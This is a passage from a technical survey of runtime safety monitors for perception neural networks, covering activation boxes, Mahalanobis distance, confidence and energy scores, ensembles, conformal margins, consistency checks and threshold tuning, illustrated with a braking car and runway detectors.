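Moving each side of the box out by 50% removes the needless alarm, but the monitor then also accepts the road sign. This enlargement doubles the box's width and height, so its area quadruples. With 40 neurons, the same enlargement would multiply the volume by about a trillion, and most of that volume would be far from any training example.

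In one test on handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues found that enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 was enough to avoid all false alarms. They determined this factor from the test images, so new images could still cause false alarms. The training images can't be used to choose the factor because the boxes already contain all their activations, so the monitor never rejects them. Developers need separate images to measure false alarms.

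One box per class is often too coarse. People seen from the front and from the side may produce two separate groups of activations, and a single box around both would include the empty space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class's activations into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an answer if the activations lie in any box of the predicted class.

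Henzinger and colleagues build the boxes only from images that the network classified correctly. Suppose the training data also contained a bush labelled "background" that the network took for a pedestrian, with activations of (1.5, 3.0). If developers extended the pedestrian box to include this point, the monitor would accept similar mistakes. Henzinger and colleagues do not consider this choice crucial for detecting unknown classes, but in their experiments, leaving out misclassified images reduced the number of missed problems. There is little reason to include misclassified images when the monitor has to catch the model's errors.

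*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of the original rule, which rejects an input if even one neuron is slightly outside its range. If each of 40 neurons had an independent 1% chance of being outside its range on a normal image, the monitor would reject about a third of normal images. The paper's score counts how many values are outside the box and, if the predicted class has several boxes, uses the lowest count. In the invented example, the pedestrian has a score of 1 and the road sign a score of 2. An alarm at 2 would therefore separate them, which no uniform enlargement of the box could do.

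Their method also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. These layers produce many thousands of values, which change whenever a pedestrian moves sideways. Yahiaoui and colleagues reduce each filter's output to three numbers: the share of positions where the filter is active, its lowest value and its highest. They report that the method separates familiar from unfamiliar images well on standard benchmarks, but this doesn't show how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

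### Distance from each class

A box ignores how neurons vary together. In the three examples above, both values rise together, yet the box also accepts (1.0, 2.6), which combines the lowest first value with the highest second value. The Mahalanobis distance, which the drone researchers used for image properties such as brightness, accounts for such relationships. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, apply it to activations:

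1. For each class *c*, calculate the average activations *μ*_c of its training images.
2. Subtract from each training image's activations the average for its class, and calculate from all these differences a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the neurons vary together.
3. For a new input with activations *f*(*x*), calculate the squared distance to every class and keep the smallest:

*D*²(*x*) = min_c (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

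4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

This amounts to describing each class by a Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points that is densest at its centre and shaped like a stretched ellipse. For the pedestrian example, with one class, the distances are:

| Activations | Box | Mahalanobis distance *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three examples | Inside | 1.4 |
| (1.3, 2.9) | Outside | 10.3 |
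| (1.0, 2.6) | Inside | 13.5 |

The point that the box accepts is further from the examples than the one it rejects. Three examples are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in practice, and even large datasets can be too small, because a layer with 500 neurons has 125,250 different variances and covariances. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that all classes share one matrix because there are usually too few examples to estimate one for each class. Sharing a matrix means assuming that every class has a cloud of the same shape, which may not be true.

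Lee and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. They set each threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of familiar images:

| Score | Unfamiliar images rejected |
|---|---|
| The network's own confidence | 32% |
| Mahalanobis distance in the last hidden layer | 55% |
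| The same, combined over several layers | 91% |
| Combined, with a small change to each image before scoring | 96% |

Much of the improvement came from the additions to the basic formula. The image adjustment listed in the last row moves every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the activations closer to the nearest class. This makes familiar and unfamiliar images easier to separate, but the monitor has to calculate derivatives through the network and then run the network again.

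*Mahalanobis++* (2025) offers a simpler improvement. It reports that the distance depends strongly on the overall size of the activations, so the original method can overlook unfamiliar images with small activations. Scaling every image's activations to the same overall size fixes this and makes the data fit the Gaussian assumption better. The scaling improved detection consistently across the network designs and datasets in the paper, so it is worth testing wherever the 2018 formula is still used.

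### Which layer to read

Cheng, Henzinger and their colleagues chose layers close to the output because they assumed that activations there are similar within a class and different between classes. But Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers were often better than the last one for detecting unfamiliar images. They combined the layers using weights fitted on validation images, so layers of little use had almost no effect on the result.

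In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) examined every layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. "Energy" is a single number calculated from all the values in a layer.

| Method | Unfamiliar images similar to the training data | Very different images |
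|---|---|---|
| Energy of the output layer | 87.58% | 91.21% |
| Energy of the best hidden layer, chosen with the answers known | 90.25% | 96.00% |
| Energies of all layers, compared with the nearest training examples | 85.09% | 88.98% |
| Mahalanobis distance over several layers | 60.43% | 73.90% |

The detector in the second row shows that hidden layers contain useful information, but nobody could build it, because it requires knowing in advance which unfamiliar images will appear. In some layers, unfamiliar images had lower energy than familiar ones, the opposite of what was expected, and the researchers reported whichever direction worked. Combining all layers doesn't require knowing the unfamiliar images in advance, but it did worse than using the output layer alone.

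No layer was best for every threat. Later layers tended to reveal new classes of object, while early layers were good at detecting blur, noise and other image damage. This is plausible because damage changes edges and textures first.

Other studies found mixed results for intermediate layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) examined networks that classify images without training on the specific classes involved. Using a single intermediate layer brought "at best, marginal and inconsistent improvements" over the final layer. Combining the final layer with intermediate ones did help for CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that intermediate layers are less sensitive to changes in the data than the last hidden layer. Lower sensitivity helps a classifier keep working under new conditions, but a monitor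 that has to detect the change may need a more sensitive layer.

The largest disagreement concerns the multi-layer Mahalanobis method. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, Lee and colleagues reported an AUROC of 99.14% for their full version, while Guglielmo and Masana measured 77.40%. The two teams used different networks, and the method has several settings that can affect the result. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results throughout this field and no agreed guidance on which layer to use in which case.

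A published ranking is therefore a weak reason to choose a layer. Developers can start with the last hidden layer and add an early one if the hazard analysis includes damaged images. They then need to compare the candidates on their own network, using examples of each threat and known errors, and confirm the choice on images they left out of the comparison. Adding layers can increase the number of alarms, as it did when Henzinger and colleagues required every monitored layer to accept an input, although most of the additional alarms were correct.

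### Memory and computing time

The memory needed depends on the method and the number of neurons. The table assumes a layer of 500 neurons, ten classes and 60,000 correctly classified training images. It includes the nearest-neighbour method, which stores the activations of training images and measures how close a new input's activations are to them.

| Method | What the monitor stores | Approximate amount |
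|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns, as a plain list | 500 bits per image | 30 million bits (3.75 MB) |
| Boxes, three per class | Two limits per neuron and box | 30,000 numbers |
| Mahalanobis distance | Ten averages and one shared matrix | 130,000 numbers |
| Nearest neighbours | 500 values per image | 30 million numbers |

Boxes are also easy to update, and they need no more memory when developers add training images. In tests by Henzinger and colleagues, checking 10,000 handwritten digits took about 2 seconds on a laptop, even with four monitored layers. A monitor that stored on/off patterns in a decision diagram took 17 seconds for one layer of 40 neurons. For a layer of 84 neurons, building that monitor ran out of memory at 8 GB. If a camera takes ten images per second, a box check at the speed measured would use about 0.2 of the 100 milliseconds available for each image.

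More precise shapes take more computation. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which also limit the sums and differences of pairs of neurons. Octagons took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes, and boxes in four layers caught more problems with fewer false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes, chosen after a preliminary study of other shapes, partly because they need little memory and are quick to check.

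### Access to a supplier's model

Many companies buy their perception model from a supplier, who may deliver it as a sealed program that returns only answers. None of the three methods works with such a program, because the monitor has to read a hidden layer for every input, although it does not have to change or retrain the model. The version by Lee and colleagues that alters each image also needs derivatives, which a supplier's program may not provide even if it lets the monitor read a hidden layer.

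Building the monitor also requires labelled data. Henzinger and colleagues note that this need not be the original training data, so a buyer can use its own labelled images if they cover the intended conditions. The supplier can instead build the monitor and deliver the finished boxes, which contain no training images, but the buyer then has to test the monitor without seeing how it was built.

Either way, the contract should cover updates. After retraining, the neuron that stayed between 2.0 and 2.6 for pedestrians may respond to something else. The old boxes would then be meaningless, so each new version of the model needs a new monitor and a new test.

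### What a rule about neurons means for safety

The factory robot's rule compares the robot's braking distance with its distance to an obstacle, and any safety engineer can explain which accident the rule prevents. Nobody can explain this for the rule "neuron 2 stays between 2.0 and 2.6". Dario and colleagues call rules on neuron values "opaque and uninformative from a system safety perspective". Engineers cannot derive the limits from a hazard, and an investigator who finds an alarm in the log learns only that the activations were unusual.

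Cheng and colleagues argue that these rules make the monitor easier to certify than a method that gives only probabilities, because any pattern it reports as unseen is certainly absent from the store, whatever the distribution of inputs on the road. However, an unseen pattern does not imply a wrong answer. With *γ* = 0, every handwritten digit that raised an alarm had a new pattern, but the network had read about nine in ten of those digits correctly.

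Dario and colleagues answer their own objection by judging such monitors on whether they reject the model's wrong predictions. The rule then needs no meaning of its own, in the same way that a smoke alarm is useful without measuring fire. This is a reasonable answer, but it shifts the whole burden of proof to the test data. A rule about braking distance also holds in situations that nobody has tested, as long as the physics is right. A rule about neurons has support only for the kinds of error in the test, and only for the version of the model that the engineers tested. A safety argument can use it as an additional layer of protection, with a measured catch rate, but it should not be the only defence against a serious hazard. (On the runway detector, a box monitor caught only about a fifth of the images that the model got wrong.)

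The test also has to include the errors that matter most, even though the monitor's design may prevent it from detecting some of them. The runway monitor reads the values that belong to each object the model has detected, so it has no values to compare when the model misses a runway and detects nothing. In the braking car, this design would fail to catch missed pedestrians, as SMIRK's safety cage does. To catch them, the monitor has to read a layer that represents the whole image, and developers need examples of correctly judged empty roads as well as of correctly detected people.

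## Checking confidence, uncertainty and consistency in the outputs

A buyer who cannot read the hidden layers of a supplier's model still receives its answers, often with a score for each. Dario and colleagues divide the monitors that use these outputs into three families: confidence scores, other estimates of uncertainty, and checks that the answers are consistent.

### The softmax score

For each class, a classifier's last layer produces a number called a logit. A higher logit means stronger support for the class, but logits have no fixed scale. The softmax function converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to one. For class *i* with logit *z*_i, the score is:

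*p*_i = exp(*z*_i) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

The simplest output monitor raises an alarm if the highest score is below a threshold. Another option is to monitor the entropy of the scores, −Σ *p*_i ln *p*_i, which takes every class into account. With three classes, the entropy ranges from 0, when one class has a score of 1, to 1.10, when all three scores are equal.

Suppose a classifier for the braking car distinguishes pedestrians, vehicles and background, in that order:

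| Image | Logits | Softmax scores | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.27 |
| B | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |
| C | 1, −2, −3 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.27 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.8 accepts A and C and rejects B.

A score of 0.94 does not mean a 94% chance of being right. Even after the network classifies a training image correctly, training can reduce the error further by pushing the logits apart, which drives the top score towards 1. Softmax also divides the whole score among the classes the network was trained on. If a dog runs onto the road, none of the three classes is right, but one of them may still get nearly all the score. Attackers alter images to get wrong answers with high confidence, and Ferreira and colleagues expect such images to fool general-purpose monitors.

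*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) explains that an object detector's confidence is the product of two scores, one for the presence of any object in a box and one for the object's class. The paper warns that this product often overstates or understates the real uncertainty. The detector also deletes boxes with a low object score, so a monitor has no score to check for a missed pedestrian unless it also reads the deleted boxes.

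### Calibration and energy scores

A classifier is calibrated if about 90% of its answers with a score of 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other score. Temperature scaling, a common correction for poor calibration, divides all logits by a number that developers choose using labelled images. Dividing the logits by 2 lowers the top score of image A from 0.94 to 0.74 and leaves the answer unchanged.

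Calibration makes the threshold interpretable but adds little information about individual images. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the images' scores, so a monitor with a suitably adjusted threshold rejects the same images as before. With more classes, the order can change somewhat. A classifier that is right 98% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.98 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold on that score can separate its errors from its correct answers. Calibration also holds only in conditions like those of the labelled images. In fog, for example, far fewer than 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 may be correct.

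The energy score uses information that softmax discards:

*E* = −ln Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their size. Images A and C have the same softmax scores, but their energies are −4.07 and −1.07. Higher energy suggests a less familiar image, so a monitor that rejects images with energies above −2 would reject C. It would accept B, whose energy is −2.68, although the classes are hardest to separate on B.

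In *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) compared such scores on five image collections. They trained a network in one setting and measured how well each score recognised images from other settings. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of new-setting images detected and the share of familiar images accepted, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

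| Collection | What changes | Network accuracy, familiar / new | Softmax | Energy | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Surroundings, such as water or grass | 94% / 24–27% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 (softmax) |
| CCT, wildlife cameras | Camera | 91% / 31% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.89 (nearest neighbour) |
| Office-31 | Type of camera | 39% / 5% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.89 (typicality) |
| Office-Home | Style, such as clip art | 40% / 11–30% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.61 (gradient size) |
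| Polyps in the colon | Hospital and equipment | 87% / 33–74% | not given | 0.74 | 0.75 (nearest neighbour) |

Despite its theoretical advantage, energy did not beat softmax on any of the four collections that had results for both. No method was best on every collection. Typicality, which uses a separate model to estimate how probable an image is, came first on Office-31 but did about as well as guessing on NICO++.

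These figures measure how well monitors detect new settings, not how well they detect errors. On Office-Home, the network misclassified 60% of familiar images, and a monitor that perfectly separated new settings from familiar ones would have accepted all of those mistakes.

A single threshold may also be unsuitable. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, found that the best threshold for one type or strength of change did not necessarily suit another. They trained a simple statistical model to predict the size of the network's error from the same kinds of score. For polyps, its predictions of the overlap between the network's outline and the true one were off by 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system could use such predictions to respond in proportion to the expected error.

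### From individual alarms to an accuracy estimate

A detector too unreliable to judge single images can still provide useful information about many images together. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues propose a framework in which engineers define requirements, identify the inputs, intermediate results and outputs that could break them, add monitors there, test the monitors, and keep logs after release. They illustrate it with a design for diagnosing heart disease from heart recordings, ultrasound images and patient records. If a monitor flags any of these inputs as unfamiliar, a clinician makes the diagnosis. They did not test this design, but suggested using the logs to estimate risk.

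The experiments on the five collections put that suggestion into practice:

1. The monitor calculates the share *t* of recent images that raised an alarm.
2. It corrects *t* for the detector's own errors. If the detector catches a share TPR of unfamiliar images and accepts a share TNR of familiar ones, the share of unfamiliar images is (*t* − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1).
3. It multiplies the shares of familiar and unfamiliar images by the network's measured accuracy on each, and adds the results.

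On NICO++, the network correctly classified 93% of familiar validation images and about 25% of unfamiliar ones. If TPR and TNR are both 0.9 and the alarm rate is 26%, the formula estimates that 20% of the images are unfamiliar. The estimated accuracy is then 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 25%, or about 79%. Engineers can use this estimate to define a property that a monitor can check without the ground truth, for example that the estimated accuracy over the last 1,000 images stays above 85%.

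Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues report that the estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. When unfamiliar images were common, the error was often ten times smaller than the error from using the validation accuracy as the estimate, but the method usually brought no improvement when such images were rare. The method also needs a reasonably good detector. On Office-Home, where the best balanced accuracy was 0.61, the denominator in step 2 is only 0.22, so a change of 2 points in the alarm rate moves the estimated share of unfamiliar images by 9 points.

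In the polyp experiment, a correct detection was assumed to cost $635, a missed polyp $6,735 and a referral to a clinician about $1,900 to $1,950. At these costs, a network without a monitor has to be right on at least 79% of images to be cheaper than referring every patient. It stopped being cheaper once about 40% of the images were unfamiliar, whereas the network with a detector stayed cheaper up to about 90%. Improving the detector reduced the cost more than an equal improvement in the network. The costs were illustrative, and the method considerably underestimated the cost of the unmonitored network at high shares of unfamiliar images.

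Like a batch test for drift, the estimate covers a period rather than a single answer. Over a shorter period, the estimate responds faster to changes but is less certain. If the unfamiliar images in service are harder than those used for calibration, the estimate is too high, and people can detect this only by labeling a sample.

### Disagreement between several predictions

A monitor can compare several predictions for the same image instead of relying on one score. An ensemble gets these from several networks trained separately for the same task, usually on the same data but from different random starting values. Monte Carlo dropout runs the image through a single network several times, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time.

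The spread of the predictions measures their disagreement. Suppose five networks give these scores for "pedestrian":

| Person in the image | Scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred figure | 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Figure in a carnival costume | 0.05, 0.10, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Figure in a winter coat | 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

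The first two images have the same average score, but for different reasons. All five networks give the blurred figure an ambiguous score, perhaps because the image contains too little information. They disagree about the costume because the training data do not determine the answer. Researchers call this second kind of uncertainty epistemic, and more training data can reduce it. For several classes, a common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For an object detector, the monitor has to match the boxes from the different predictions before it can compare their corners.

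The main drawback of ensembles and dropout is the computing time they need. The smaller of the two runway detectors that Zouzou and colleagues tested needs 15.8 billion calculations per image, so an ensemble of five would need 79 billion. If one run takes 15 milliseconds, five take 75 of the 100 milliseconds between two camera images, and 20 dropout runs take 300 milliseconds, unless the hardware can process several at once. Dropout uses less memory than an ensemble because the system stores only one network, but they note that it requires changes to the model and its training.

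The more serious limit is that networks trained on the same data have the same gaps. In the winter coat example, all five networks miss the person and agree with each other, so the monitor raises no alarm. Five detectors trained on SMIRK's three simulated people would have seen no more kinds of clothing than a single detector trained on them.

Using different network designs may help. Zouzou and colleagues measured how well the boxes from two different detectors overlapped with the true runway and found no clear correlation between the two sets of overlap scores. This suggests that small position errors were largely independent. But both detectors found almost every runway in the validation images, so the comparison provides little information about images on which both fail completely.

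### Prediction sets and enlarged boxes

Conformal prediction, used earlier to add a calibrated margin to predicted robustness, can also add one to a model's output. For a classifier, it produces a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If calibration gives a cut-off of 0.2, image A produces the set {pedestrian} and image B the set {pedestrian, vehicle}. To be cautious, a car could brake whenever the set contains "pedestrian". When the classifier is confidently wrong, however, the set is still small and leaves out the right class.

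For the runway detectors, the margin enlarges the box. The next stage of the landing system crops the image to the box and looks for the runway's four corners. If fewer than three corners are visible, the aircraft's calculated position becomes unreliable, so the box has to contain the whole runway. Standard detectors are not trained to ensure this. They scored above 96 out of 100 on the usual measure of overlap, but only about 1 when a box also had to contain the entire runway.

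Zouzou and colleagues aimed for 70% of boxes to contain the whole runway. They calibrated a separate margin for each side of the box and divided the permitted error of 30% equally among the four sides, or 7.5% each. The margin was either a fixed number of pixels or a fixed proportion of the box's width or height.

| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average increase in box length | Average margin per side |
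|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 16% | 8.8 pixels |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 13% | 12.2 pixels |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 13% | 7.0 pixels |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 11% | 9.9 pixels |

"Length" here means the square root of the area. All four versions exceeded the target, probably because dividing the error among the sides is cautious. The enlarged boxes scored between 53 and 57 on the stricter measure, and the usual score fell by 0.7 to 4.2 points.

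About a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway, so an actual landing system would need a stricter target and larger boxes. The coverage also counts only boxes that the detector produced, so a missed runway does not lower it. The margin follows a fixed rule and does not grow when an image is unusually difficult. The enlarged box therefore protects the next stage from ordinary position errors, but it gives the monitor no signal that an image is dangerous. When the margin is too small, the first sign in operation may be a missing runway corner in the next stage.

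### Checking consistency without a score

Some wrong answers conflict with basic facts about the world. A monitor can detect such conflicts even if the model gives its answer a confidence score of 0.99.

For example, the monitor can check whether a detected person's height in the image is plausible given their distance, which the radar supplies. A camera with a focal length of *f* pixels shows an object of height *H* at distance *d* with a height of about *f* × *H* / *d* pixels. If *f* is 800, a person 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres appears 34 pixels high. A detected figure 90 pixels high at that distance would be 4.5 metres tall, so the monitor can reject it. To allow for children and tall adults, the limits could be 1.0 and 2.1 metres, or 20 and 42 pixels at that distance.

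Position can be checked in a similar way. If the camera is 1.2 metres above a flat road, the feet of a person 40 metres away appear 24 pixels below the horizon. A figure whose feet are far above that level would be floating, so a monitor can check SMIRK's rule that pedestrians do not fly by measuring where the feet appear. But if the road ahead rises by 2%, the feet move up by 16 pixels, so the monitor needs either wide limits or information about the slope.

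The monitor can also check how far a person moves between frames. A sprinter at 10 m/s covers one metre in that time, or 20 pixels at a distance of 40 metres. A jump of 120 pixels at that distance would mean a speed of 60 m/s, so at least one of the two detections is wrong or they belong to different people. The monitor first has to subtract the shift caused by the car's own rotation, which is about 14 pixels per frame when the car turns at 10 degrees per second.

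Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, generalised such checks. A model assertion is a short program that reads a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number, where zero means no objection and higher values mean a more severe problem. Their examples came from errors that developers had noticed:

- A car appears in one video image, disappears in the next and then returns.
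- Several vehicles overlap in a way that is physically unrealistic.
- The diagnosis from a heart recording switches rapidly between normal and atrial fibrillation, although medical guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for that diagnosis.

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code, and between 88% and 100% of the alarms pointed to real errors. These percentages don't measure the share of all errors that the assertions caught. Some of the errors they caught had confidence scores in the top 10%, so a confidence monitor would have accepted them. Developers can use the flagged images for retraining.

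In 2021, Chen and colleagues built a monitor for object detectors that, according to Dario and colleagues, looks for abnormal sizes and locations, labels that switch class, and objects that disappear. Dario and colleagues caution that these checks depend heavily on the application and on expert knowledge. Their own runway experiment did not include such a check, and the PerceMon tests did not establish how many errors the rules catch, so the evidence for consistency checks is still weak relative to their practical appeal.

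The timing of a check also matters. Kang and colleagues can fill in a car that the model misses in one image by using the images before and after it. In a moving vehicle, the later image arrives 0.1 seconds after the error. That delay is harmless when correcting training data, but on the road it leaves the vehicle less distance in which to brake.

### Agreement between sensors

Another assertion by Kang and colleagues compares a camera with a laser scanner. It projects the laser's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and counts those that do not overlap with any camera detection. A conflict means at least one source is wrong, but the assertion cannot identify which. A car could compare its radar and camera in a similar way by matching the direction of each radar object with the position of a figure detected in the camera image.

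Redundancy helps only if one sensor can compensate for the other's failure. Suppose radar and camera each miss 1% of pedestrians independently. If either can trigger braking, the car misses a pedestrian only when both fail, which happens in 1 of 10,000 encounters. SMIRK runs its pedestrian detector only after a radar detection, so both have to succeed, and the car would miss about 2% of pedestrians. This arrangement reduces ghost braking but misses more pedestrians.

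Even the figure of 1 in 10,000 is too optimistic if the sensors have a common weakness. If a parked van hides one pedestrian in 1,000 from both, the combined miss rate is at least 1 in 1,000. Wrong timestamps or a displaced mount can also make correct readings disagree. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a backup sensor can help with a hardware defect but not with a familiar object that looks unusual. A second camera would show the same winter coat, and a detector trained on the same data would probably miss it too. Radar is more useful here because it detects the object without recognising the clothes.

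### A pedestrian missed in every image

The consistent miss is the hardest case for the monitors described here, and it was also the largest gap in the braking car's list of properties. In the table, "labelled recordings" are recordings in which someone has marked the correct answers afterwards.

| Family | Property it represents | What it misses | How the miss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and energy | The score stays on the safe side of a limit | Confident errors, and objects without a box | Wrong answers with good scores in labelled recordings |
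| Ensembles and dropout | The predictions differ by less than a limit | Errors common to all predictions | Wrong answers with little disagreement in labelled recordings |
| Sets and enlarged boxes | The output with its margin contains the right answer | Undetected objects, and conditions unlike calibration | Coverage below the target in labelled recordings, or a failure in the next stage |
| Consistency over time | Objects change only in physically possible ways | Steady, plausible errors | No sign in the outputs; perhaps a driver who brakes when the car does not |
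| Agreement between sensors | Each object found by one sensor has a match in the other | Objects that both sensors miss | A collision, near miss or driver's intervention without an earlier alarm |

Of these, a comparison with the radar is the most direct way to catch the consistent error while there is still time to brake. The monitor could raise an alarm if an object on a collision course has no matching camera detection in five consecutive images. At ten images per second, the fifth arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at 15 m/s covers 6 metres in that time. The earlier example required an alarm at a gap of 29.75 metres, so the first of the five images must come when the gap is at least 35.75 metres.

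Harmless objects that the camera correctly ignored, such as a metal plate on the road, would also trigger the rule. Slowing gently while the conflict lasts is less disruptive than full braking if the alarm is false, and it shortens the stopping distance if there is a person ahead.

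## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the monitor

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer for 1 input in 1,000. A monitor catches 90% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the right answers. Over a million inputs, this is the result:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right answer | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms, or 1.8%, point to a real error, because the model gives 999 right answers for every wrong one. The braking car's camera takes ten images per second, so a million images cover about 28 hours of driving, with a false alarm every two seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real at the same catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. If the model were improved to make only 1 error in 10,000 images, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009% to reach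 the same target.

Developers can easily overlook this problem because test sets usually contain a far higher share of errors than ordinary use. If half of the test answers were wrong, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would point to real errors.

### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms, so the choice depends on how much harm an unnecessary fallback does. The monitor above causes about 55 needless interventions for each error it catches. That may be acceptable if the car only stops accelerating for a moment, but not if it brakes at full power with traffic behind it.

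A monitor can have a low average number of needless alarms per error caught even if the last tightening of its threshold achieved little. In the handwritten-digit experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the monitor with *γ* = 1 raised fewer than four needless alarms for each error it caught. Reducing *γ* to 0 caught more errors, but each additional error caught came with about 14 more needless alarms. A team should stop tightening when the next error caught is no longer worth the extra interventions. It can also set two thresholds, so that a moderately suspicious score slows the car and only a very suspicious one makes it brake hard.

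Requiring several alarms in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of images, three in a row would occur about once every 8,000 images, or every 13 minutes. In practice, a shadow that causes one false alarm is usually still there in the next image, so the improvement is smaller. Waiting for the third image takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 metres. The monitor would also never act on an error that raises an alarm only in every other image.

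The threshold also depends on the data developers use to tune it. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image collections, two networks and four methods (boxes, Mahalanobis distance, softmax and energy). They exposed each monitor to nine threats, including new classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on four sets of images and measured the result on separate images.

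The first method chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of errors caught). In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a monitor that rejected every image. The cause was the mix of right and wrong model answers in the tuning data. If 80% of the model's answers on a tuning set are wrong, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89, which is hard to beat.

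Dang and colleagues then tried two remedies. Balancing the tuning data before calculating F1 gave cautious monitors that missed fewer errors. Using the g-mean, the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of right answers accepted, led to fewer false alarms. The g-mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Setting the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of right answers, a common convention, did worse than the g-mean on both balanced measures.

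Dang and colleagues got the best thresholds by tuning on the same threat they later tested. They consider this unrealistic, because a monitor is supposed to protect against threats that nobody foresaw. Adding a mixture of other threats to the tuning data did not make up for leaving out the tested one. If the threat is unknown, they recommend tuning with only familiar data and the g-mean. If the safety analysis has identified a threat, developers should add examples of that threat and leave out unrelated ones.

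The g-mean ignores how rare errors are. The monitor at the start of this section scores 0.92 whether the model is wrong on one input in two or one in a thousand. The g-mean also ignores the drawbacks of using the fallback. It is a reasonable starting point for comparing thresholds, but the final choice should take into account the expected error rate and the consequences of missed errors and false alarms.

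### From single images to whole journeys

Engineers cannot calculate how often a car will fail on a journey by multiplying the failure rate per image by the number of images. Suppose two detectors each process 4,000 images, 40 for each of 100 pedestrians, and both miss the pedestrian in 40 images, a miss rate of 1%. The first detector misses 40 different people in one image each, and the car still brakes for all of them. The second misses the same person in all 40 images, and the car hits that person.

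The same applies to false alarms. If a monitor raises them independently on 5% of images, 87% of encounters with 40 images contain at least one. If they occur at the same rate per image but fill some encounters completely and leave the others untouched, only 5% of encounters are affected. A driver would find a car with the first monitor unusable.

A test should therefore count encounters and journeys directly, with the persistence rule and the fallback switched on. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes running the same scenarios in a simulator with and without the monitor. Developers can then count the accidents the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

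### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for comparing monitors across applications. In their simplest form, each is a share of all inputs:

| Measure | Share of all inputs | Value in the opening example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Wrong answer, rejected | 0.0009 |
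| Residual hazard | Wrong answer, accepted | 0.0001 |
| Availability cost | Right answer, rejected | 0.04995 |

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error share, which is 0.001 in the example. Dividing the safety gain by this share gives the 90% catch rate, and dividing the availability cost by the share of right answers gives the 5% false alarm rate.

The general definitions do not assume that all errors are equally serious. Engineers give each outcome one value for safety and another for progress with the system's task:

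- Safety gain is the average safety with the monitor minus the average safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the average safety with a perfect model minus the average safety with the monitored one.
- Availability cost is the average progress without the monitor minus the average progress with it.

With these definitions, misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 can be given more weight than misreading a limit of 30 as 20. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later used the three measures to test a monitor for a car's perception.

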